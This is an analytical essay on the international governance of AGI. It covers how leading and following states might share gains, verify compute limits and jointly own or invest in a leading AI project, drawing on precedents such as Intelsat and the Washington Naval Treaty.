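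If AGI lowered the follower's chance only to 45%, the follower could count on 36 in each later year. A payment of 76 this year would then bring its total to 400, which the leader could afford. The leader could therefore compensate the follower if power shifted slowly, but might not be able to in an intelligence explosion.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and calls it especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead.

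Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power this much between nuclear states. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that no state could safely rely on AGI to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, partly because it could never test such an attack realistically. If he is right, the follower's position would not collapse in a year, and the leader would have less to gain by breaking its word. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. Nuclear weapons might also protect China's territory without securing it any share of the income from AGI, and most middle powers have no nuclear weapons to protect them.

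### What could hold a deal together

Exchanging things in stages can reduce the need for trust. A follower that makes chips could deliver them every three months, and the leader could hand over an agreed amount of compute each time. If either side stopped, the other would lose at most three months' deliveries. This works as long as the leader needs the next delivery. Once the leader could use AGI to make the chips at home, it would have no reason to keep its side of the deal. The follower should therefore ask for most of its share early, in a form the leader can't easily take back. Chips inside the follower's own borders would be safer than a promise of future income. At the extreme, the follower could own part of the leading AI project.

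The leader could also make its promise credible by giving hostages, meaning valuable things that the other side can seize or disable. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. If the leader broke its promise, the host countries could cut off the electricity or seize the chips.

The hostages have to be worth at least as much as the leader would gain by cheating, which is 20% of everything in the earlier example. They also have to keep pace with the leader's growth. If a third of the leader's compute is abroad and it then doubles its total by building only at home, the foreign share falls to a sixth. A useful agreement would fix the share of compute abroad, including new construction, and let the host countries check it. China would gain little from American data centres in Germany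 unless it trusted Germany to act on China's behalf.

Finke discusses a more direct version, in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt another's development by withholding its key. Such hardware could in principle give even a much weaker state a veto. Finke doesn't assume it will be available, and instead assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters to a state that wants others to keep trading with it, but Finke says it is uncertain whether a state with advanced AI would still gain much from trade with states that lack it.

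AI itself might eventually solve the commitment problem. For example, a leader could train its models to refuse to violate the agreement, and let inspectors confirm this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a few years of research could probably make this work for the models of the time, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A promise to share the gains from superintelligence would depend on making it work for those more capable models. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine AI negotiators that see both sides' secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else. These could help states reach a deal, but wouldn't ensure that the winner kept it.

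### Sharing the gains or limiting the technology

An agreement to share gains and guarantee sovereignty deals with dominance directly by limiting what the winner may do to everyone else. It does little about accidents, since it lets AI development continue. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because a follower would notice if payments stopped or foreign robots took over its ports, but by then the winner might be too strong to punish.

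The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an encouraging precedent. Two and a half years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no country could claim territory in space. The treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, but no country has yet had a profitable opportunity to break it. It would be much harder to uphold if AGI made industry in space profitable, and Davidson describes how a leader might then claim the solar system's resources.

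Agreements to limit AI itself face less of a commitment problem because each side gives something up at the same time, and inspectors could catch a state cheating before it had won. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

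The draft treaty measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would be free of controls.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

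Sixteen H100 chips running at half their peak speed with low-precision arithmetic would take about two years to reach the forbidden level. The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods could make AI more capable without more computing power. Countries could keep using existing models.

While it lasted, this treaty would do more than a sharing agreement to stop one state from dominating through AGI, because it aims to halt AI development before AI can automate AI research, so no state would have AGI. The United States would still have most of the world's chips, but it could use them only to run fairly weak models, which can't replace most workers. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps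 a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

The treaty would also concentrate power, in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, with room for others later. The coalition could use sanctions on countries that refused to join, and would disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. A middle power could avoid an order set by one state but still be subject to one set by two, at least on AI. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as the most responsive arrangement, and their treaty would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

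### Limits set by the companies

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed looser limits on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

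OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested that each company promise not to go beyond a certain pretraining loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Four days after the OpenAI proposal, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Companies could also game it, and a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

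These limits could reduce the risk of dominance by preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, which Kaplan wants to avoid. Such self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, the quickest way for a small lead to become a huge one. If every leading developer stopped at the same level, followers would have time to reach it.

However, a limit on how far AI may surpass people would take effect only after AI had matched them, so it would permit AGI. It would restrict how capable each model is, but not how many copies a country runs. Davidson's growth argument requires only large numbers of AI workers as good as people, so a country with far more compute could still pull ahead. The limit is also voluntary. If American companies observed it and Chinese companies didn't, China could overtake the United States, so the proposal would probably need the backing of both governments.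 Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries see a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

### Inspections and exits

Scher and Thiergart review how two governments that distrust each other could check each other's compliance. The governments would track advanced chips, because only a few factories make them, while secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could start almost immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

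Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe several methods:

- A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust.
- Engineers could restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, leaving enough to deliver a model's answers but too little for the groups to train a new model together.
- A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could check its work without revealing secrets. Engineers might design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.
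- Inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers.

Most of the technical methods need years of development, but in the meantime governments could make up for much of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. A cheat might split a training run among many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to watch even fairly small data centres.

Restricting data flows is attractive because it lets countries keep using AI. For the same reason, it would do little to limit an economic lead if the permitted models were good enough to replace workers. Inspectors would then have to track how much AI each country was running as well as what it was training.

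Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states would accept inspections this intrusive. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military AI are often identical and checking one means exposing the other. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The cartel might ease military fears, but it would leave an economic leader free to grow and could help its members keep newcomers out.

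A treaty that limits AI also has to set out how the limits end. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental agreements and found none that named the conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly covered how a single state could leave. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. The parties would then raise the limits in steps. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. In one sample of 86 agreements, three-quarters required roughly that much notice or more.

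The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the agreements in Finke's review, capped American, British and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. The United States could have outbuilt both Britain and Japan, but it accepted the limits, partly to save money. Japan decided that its share was too small and gave the required two years' notice at the end of 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

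Two years was long enough for the other navies to order new ships, but four months might be much too short if AI could improve dramatically in that time. Raising the limits gradually would help, but the country with the most compute would still have an advantage after each increase. Finke's conditions concern safety, so a state worried about dominance would want other conditions, such as a cap on any member's share of compute or proof that promised transfers had taken place.

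### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question these payoffs. The first three rows of the next table are theirs, and the last row adds a punishment for racing. The numbers are payoffs to one state, and in the first three rows only the order of the numbers matters.

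| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing together is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Racing alone brings punishment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum estimate the danger of racing as higher because a race leaves less time for safety research and could weaken nuclear deterrence. They estimate the reward as lower because rivals might steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before it could dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row.

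That is true only in a strict sense. If the other state holds back, a state in the third row gets 3 whether or not it races, but if the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse than holding back and sometimes better, so a nervous government would still race.

In the last row, each state wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races, so the contest becomes a problem of trust. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could raise that confidence, and sanctions could punish a state that raced, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that there are few concrete proposals for strong enough punishments. They also note that a catastrophe such as human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. In that case, a state might prefer to hold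 back even if the other raced, and each might try to frighten the other into holding back.

What governments believe partly determines which version is right. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warned that an American sprint could provoke it to start. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the first row. He has also said that slowing down would help China catch up.

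### Rehearsals for an agreement

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies in an invented crisis, are the closest thing to an experiment on whether states would reach agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Teams chose policies and research, then dealt with the consequences as AI became more capable. They repeatedly reached international agreements but often struggled to keep them robust. Races were destabilising, and cybersecurity was critical because stolen technology could change who was ahead.

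Participants in the RAND exercises in *Infinite Potential* advised only the American government, so the exercises couldn't test whether two governments would reach an agreement. But those who believed in a first-mover advantage gave aggressive advice, which suggests that this belief could make an agreement harder to reach.

This evidence is weak. The findings from Intelligence Rising are the observations of people who ran the game, and its rules reflect their view of how AI develops. Players also lose nothing in real life when they give up a lead. Still, the players' agreements were hard to sustain once signed, which is where the theory predicts trouble.

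### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but mainly about accidents. During the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would set up a protocol for AI safety. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

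On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky's *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). The talks did not cover American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

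Later that month, the two sides agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to a communication channel (Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said Trump had directed a dialogue on superintelligence that would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

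An alert system could prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, and might give officials practice in sharing information, which a larger agreement would require. But an agreement on the announced topics would not limit either country's lead or commit it to sharing anything. The most obvious concession for the United States to offer is easing its export controls, but those controls are also a main source of its advantage in compute.

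Bessent's remark about being in the lead points to another difficulty, because the more certain American officials are of winning, the larger the share they will want. On the square-root figures, they should accept no less than 64% if they put their chances at 80%, and no less than 98% if they put them at 99%. A lead can still make talks easier for the country that has it, since a government that feels behind may refuse to freeze its disadvantage.

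## Joint ownership of the leading AI project

A follower that owns part of the leading AI project has to trust the leader less than one that has only the leader's promise. A part-owner can vote and earn income from the start, and it may have some of the equipment on its own territory. Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Proposals for an international project often use those two as models, but neither was a business.

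### Why the United States shared its satellites

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One of the plans he accepted was a global network of communications satellites, a technology in which the country was ahead. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), no ally had put much pressure on him to share the network. His officials wanted to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, gain influence in developing countries, and prevent a monopoly by the American telephone company AT&T, whose planned satellites would mainly have served rich countries.

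The United States could have built the network alone. COMSAT, a private company Congress set up to work with foreign partners, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement. But a global network needed ground stations in other countries and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote.

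European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a group for the best terms they could get. Washington insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans, and kept the talks out of the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays there. The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress had created COMSAT.

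### How American voting power fell

Under the interim rules, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member's quota set its share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%. The first figure should probably be about 61%, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would have reduced 60.1% to 49.9%, below that minimum.

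With 61% of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5, so it also needed some European votes. On some of these matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. No decision could pass if the United States opposed it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

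The allies gained a satellite service, a return on their investment and a say in how the network developed. They could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, and the agreement excluded rockets. Until the Ariane rocket first flew in 1979, Europe had no launcher of its own that could put a communications satellite into the high orbit Intelsat used. So although the allies owned part of the network, the only practical way for them to build another was with rockets that Washington controlled. When France and Germany wanted to launch their own communications satellite in 1974, the United States agreed only if they didn't use it commercially.

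The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, were much less favourable to the United States. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's investment to how much it used the satellites, and capped any member's votes on the board at 40%. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however few votes they had. The United States could therefore no longer pass a substantive decision without the support of at least three other governors, and on a board of 20, 17 governors could overrule it.

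Washington had promised this renegotiation in 1964 in return for control over the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans were willing to wait. If they had expected the lead to grow, a promise to renegotiate later would have been worth much less to them.

Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business. It became a private company in 2001, but a treaty body called ITSO remained. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes an amendment meant to help member states protect the orbital positions and frequencies that Intelsat had acquired before privatization.

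Intelsat shows that a leading country may share a valuable technology voluntarily and later accept fewer votes. But communications satellites could not have made the American economy outgrow all the others, as AGI might. Armed forces also built separate networks for their secrets, whereas the same AGI model might be used to run a factory and plan a war. The allies would have more bargaining power than they had over Intelsat, because the United States needs their chips and chipmaking machines far more than it ever needed their satellite technology.

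### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a plan based on the precedent, with a draft treaty. MacAskill says the details are almost certainly wrong, but he wants a concrete plan ready in case political opinion suddenly shifts.

The project would have nine founding members. Five would be the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their role in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, which MacAskill hopes would make China more willing to join later. Other governments, large companies and individuals could buy shares.

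| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other investors | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't attack members or train very large models without permission. Half of the 10% would go to countries in good standing in equal amounts, and the other half would go to them in proportion to population.

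The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build AGI and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project unless the project approved and could check that the model wouldn't be able to automate much AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted to stop AGI rather than to build it first.

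MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The countries in good standing would get their 10% free, so the investors would have to cover that part of the cost. If the investors split the cost in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $580 billion and the other eight founders would together pay about $170 billion. The eight founders' payment is a third of what Leicht thinks a separate frontier project for middle powers would cost, and it would buy them a place in the leading project instead of a competitor that might fail.

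### Who could pass or block a decision

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, weighted by equity. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These major decisions include which company builds the AI, what values and limits it has, when to deploy it, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

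The next table assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares and that governments buy all the shares for sale, because companies and individuals would have no votes.

| In favour | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Passes | Fails |
| The same six, with 6% from other countries | 67.4% | 6 | Passes | Passes |
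| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except four smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. Any four of the other founders could block a major decision. Countries outside the founding group could not, even if they all voted together, because they would have 33% of the votes and blocking takes just over a third.

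Company investment could further increase American voting power. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 67.5%. Washington could then reach two-thirds on its own, though it would still need five other founders to agree. The treaty could prevent this by limiting how much equity companies may buy.

The list of major decisions includes enforcement of the project's agreements, so the United States could veto any action against itself. The list omits changes to the 10²⁷ limit, which the project may adjust as technology improves. On a literal reading, the United States could lower that limit alone, restricting what every other member may train.

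### Keys and switches

Voting rules wouldn't help much if the United States took over the project once it had AGI. Any agreement of this kind faces this commitment problem, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Only half the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could decrypt the model without six of the nine founders.

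He doesn't specify how many founders would have to agree to use the kill switches. If one were enough, New Zealand could shut down the whole project over an unrelated dispute. If all nine had to agree, the United States could never be shut out. Nick Bostrom describes a compromise in which data centres run only while they keep receiving signed messages from enough countries. If they needed messages from seven of the nine founders, any three could stop them.

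Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than a running one. A data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that controls the building might be able to copy it then. The copy could run in other American data centres that had no kill switches. The safeguard therefore depends on chips that can hide what they are processing from whoever physically holds them, even a government with a great deal of time and money.

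### From one state to a bloc

Four smaller founders could stop the United States from deploying a model that served only American interests, while no foreign government can do so today. MacAskill also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will demand checks on their power. This is plausible if the members stay independent. But Washington needs only five of the eight to agree, and it could offer them separate deals on trade or defence.

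For the rest of the world, the project might replace one dominant state with a dominant bloc. The founders have about 9% of the world's people and roughly 45% of its output. With the rest of the European Union, the bloc would produce more than half, the share Davidson thinks it would need to outgrow everyone else. It would have a monopoly on AGI, decide which countries were in good standing, and cut the others off from all AI-related trade, which comes close to setting the world's economic order. MacAskill concedes that the small membership is unjust to most people, but thinks the realistic alternative may be one country making all the decisions.

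Non-members in good standing would at least get some of the benefits and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. But they couldn't enforce this promise, because the founders would own the kill switches and the parts of the model.

Another problem is that the treaty would be temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the leader's advantage was shrinking. But if output doubled every year after AGI, the project's economy could be 32 times larger by the deadline, and whoever controlled it would have little need to compromise. Intelsat's 1964 agreement also stayed in force until the members replaced it. A similar clause in the AI treaty would let the United States keep its 52% by refusing every new proposal.

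### Shares instead of a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes an alternative that is closer to the way companies already develop AI. One or more companies would build AGI under ordinary government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. Bostrom presents this as an option to compare with others, without strongly endorsing it.

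In the version with one company, "AGI Corp" would be listed on a stock exchange, probably in the United States. Investors from any one country, including rivals, might own up to 20%. The American government could help the company by restricting its competitors and letting it buy them. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, so they would have a personal reason to defend these promises.

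Bostrom argues that property rights may protect foreigners better than a treaty. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended this cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. American law lets a later act of Congress override a treaty, but the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, including foreigners' property.

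However, compensation would not preserve foreign shareholders' influence. If the American government bought AGI Corp at a fair price just before an intelligence explosion, they would be rich but would have no say in what came next. Governments can also freeze assets without formally taking them, as the United States and its allies did in 2022 with around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A Chinese state fund considering a 20% stake in AGI Corp would surely take that risk into account.

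### Income without control

Shares could spread income quite widely. Suppose AGI Corp made a profit of $10 trillion a year and paid American corporate tax at 21%. A country whose citizens owned 1% of the company would be entitled to $79 billion a year. The American government would collect $2.1 trillion in tax without owning any shares. Bostrom acknowledges this advantage for the host country.

He compares the model with a national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Global share ownership has a Gini of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned anything, the figure would be 0.96. Foreign investment is somewhat more equal by this measure, but both distributions are extremely unequal, and most people in poor countries own no shares.

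Investors would also have to pay for their shares. If investors already expected AGI, the price would reflect much of the future profit, so a poor country couldn't get rich by buying in late. The shares would be more like insurance, because they would pay most if AGI succeeded, which is also when the country's own workers and industries might lose most.

Control is harder to spread than profits. Bostrom suggests different classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If, for example, one share in every thousand had 1,000 votes and the rest had one each, the 1,000-vote shares would carry just over half of all the votes. A country that owned 20% of the company through one-vote shares would then get 20% of the dividends but only 10% of the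 votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute both profits and votes widely, but the people who control AI companies now have good reason to keep the votes.

Even a foreign majority of shareholders couldn't overrule the host government. In June 2026, a foreigner who owned part of Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 along with every other foreigner. Bostrom regards the government's power as a safeguard, because both the company and the state could block a dangerous model. But Americans would probably hold both vetoes.

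On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper objected that its proposal would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the windfall, for example by adding ten percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. Another reader pointed out that executives might build an AI that favoured them over the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials running a government project could abuse their position too. He is right, but share ownership still does not solve the problem.

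A third objection was that the model might not work if a Chinese company led, because property rights are weaker in China. By Bostrom's definition, such a company would fit the model only if foreign investors could rely on their rights. Other countries might therefore not have this option if China developed AGI first.

### National and UN-led projects

The obvious alternatives are for one government to build AGI alone or for all governments to build it through the United Nations. The table gives a rough comparison, assuming that the United States leads in every case except the last.

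| Model | Feasibility | Speed | Safety | Protection of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Needs no foreign consent, but a lot of public money | Fast once funded | Strong security, but rivals have most reason to race | Almost none |
| MacAskill's project | Low unless Washington expects AGI soon | A treaty first, then large training runs | Could pause if it had a monopoly | Vetoes for founders, promises for others |
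| Open Global Investment | High, since it resembles current practice | Can start at once | Depends on regulation and the number of companies | Income for those who invest |
| UN-led project | Very low | Slowest | Could end the race, but hard to keep secrets | Strongest on paper |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly compares private projects, a national project and one that the United States runs with allies and companies. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, but behind a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but his reasoning about peace is persuasive. A president would find it hard to secretly plan a surprise attack using a project that several governments helped to run.

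Belfield doubts, though, that the United States would give its allies votes. His model is the F-35 fighter jet program, in which allies shared costs and received work and access in tiers, while Washington kept the main decisions and first use. He expects an AI project to consult allies, who could complain or leave. Leaving would be a serious threat only until the project could make its own chips instead of relying on theirs. MacAskill's formal vetoes would protect allies for longer, which would make Washington more reluctant to grant them.

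Whether the United States would agree to joint ownership depends on what its leaders believe about AI. MacAskill describes two cases. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity did, the main reason to take on partners is to share the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they might make much larger concessions to secure the chip supply and avoid a conflict, and allies might make more extreme threats. He thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to hold the first view.

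The main disagreement about safety is whether a monopoly would be better than competition. A single project with a large lead could stop for several months to test its models, whereas a company with rivals close behind might lose its place if it did. But a monopoly removes the competition that would keep prices low, and a mistake or a coup inside it would affect everyone. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. MacAskill favours a monopoly, though he worries about concentrated power and bad decisions. Larger training runs under his plan would also bring AGI sooner, which he would accept in exchange for more control over how fast it then develops.

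A UN-led project would give outsiders the best formal protection and would be more likely to include China. But it would need governments that distrust one another to agree, and any permanent member of the Security Council might be able to block its work. Bostrom adds that a staff drawn from nearly 200 countries could hardly protect the model from theft. The United States rejected a UN-led approach to satellites in 1962, when much less was at stake.

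Governments could combine these models by buying shares in AI companies now and later signing a treaty that adds guarantees for foreign owners and shared control of the data centres. Bostrom suggests this order because company law already exists, while a treaty might come too late. If the treaty never came, early shareholders would still have a claim on the profits, but they would need the host government's permission to use the AI they partly owned.

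## Access to models and shares of the proceeds

A country can benefit from an AI project without owning part of it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that leading states and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and the money that AI earns. These differ in how much they cost the provider and whether the provider can take them back.

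### Sharing the resources for building AI

The main resources for developing AI are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could share compute, much as European countries share the equipment at CERN, or pay for developers in poorer countries to rent it from cloud companies. Dennis and colleagues want the intended users to help decide who gets compute, but whoever paid for the chips would probably make the final decision.

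Sharing compute leaves the leader with less because two countries can't use the same chip at once. Suppose the leader has 90 units and the follower has 10, about the ratio Parrack estimates for the United States and China. If the leader hands over 10 units, it has 80 and the follower has 20, so the ratio falls from 9:1 to 4:1. A leader that wants to stay ahead would be very reluctant to do this for a rival. It would lose much less by giving chips to small countries, but that would also do little to limit its dominance.

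Chips are also of limited use on their own. Many governments could afford the compute that trained GPT-4, which cost an estimated $78 million, but they would also need engineers, data and a reliable electricity supply. Training more engineers may not help if they leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Knowledge of training methods costs almost nothing to copy, but companies guard it because their business depends on it.

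### Sharing finished models

A developer can let people use a model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. It can also publish the model's weights for anyone to download. The developer normally makes this choice, but its government can overrule it, as the American government did in June 2026.

Sharing a model costs the developer less than giving away chips, but someone has to pay to run it. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was more than a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest lower prices for poorer countries, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month. Even free access would not reach many people, because about a third of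 the world's population has no reliable internet connection.

Access to a model narrows the gap in how much AI each country uses, but not the gap in hardware or in the ability to build the next model. Access could even help the leader, because if foreign hospitals use an American model through an API, the developer can learn from their use and improve the model. In Sytsma's simulation, this kind of learning is one reason a lead grows.

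### Access that the provider can withdraw

| What the follower receives | Can the provider take it back? | What the follower still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through an app or API | Yes, at once | An internet connection |
| Rented cloud compute | Yes, at once | A model and engineers |
| Chips in its own data centre | No, unless they have remote controls | Electricity, repairs and eventually new chips |
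| Downloaded weights | No | Chips, and newer models to keep up |
| Trained engineers | No, but they may emigrate | Chips and data |
| Yearly payments | Future payments only | Someone willing to sell it AI |

The longer a country uses a model that the provider can withdraw, the more dependent it may become. Suppose a model raises a country's output from 100 to 150. At first, losing the model would cut output by a third. But if the country's older skills and systems decayed by 5% a year from disuse, after ten years it could produce only 60 without the model. Losing it would then cut output by 60%, so the country might accept much harsher terms to keep access than it would have at the start. If it had kept an older, downloaded model that let it produce 120, it would lose only 20%.

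Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could use such dependence to force policies on other countries. It could also restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions as a form of benefit sharing. Some agreements might forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use the provider's cloud services, which would prevent them from building a fallback.

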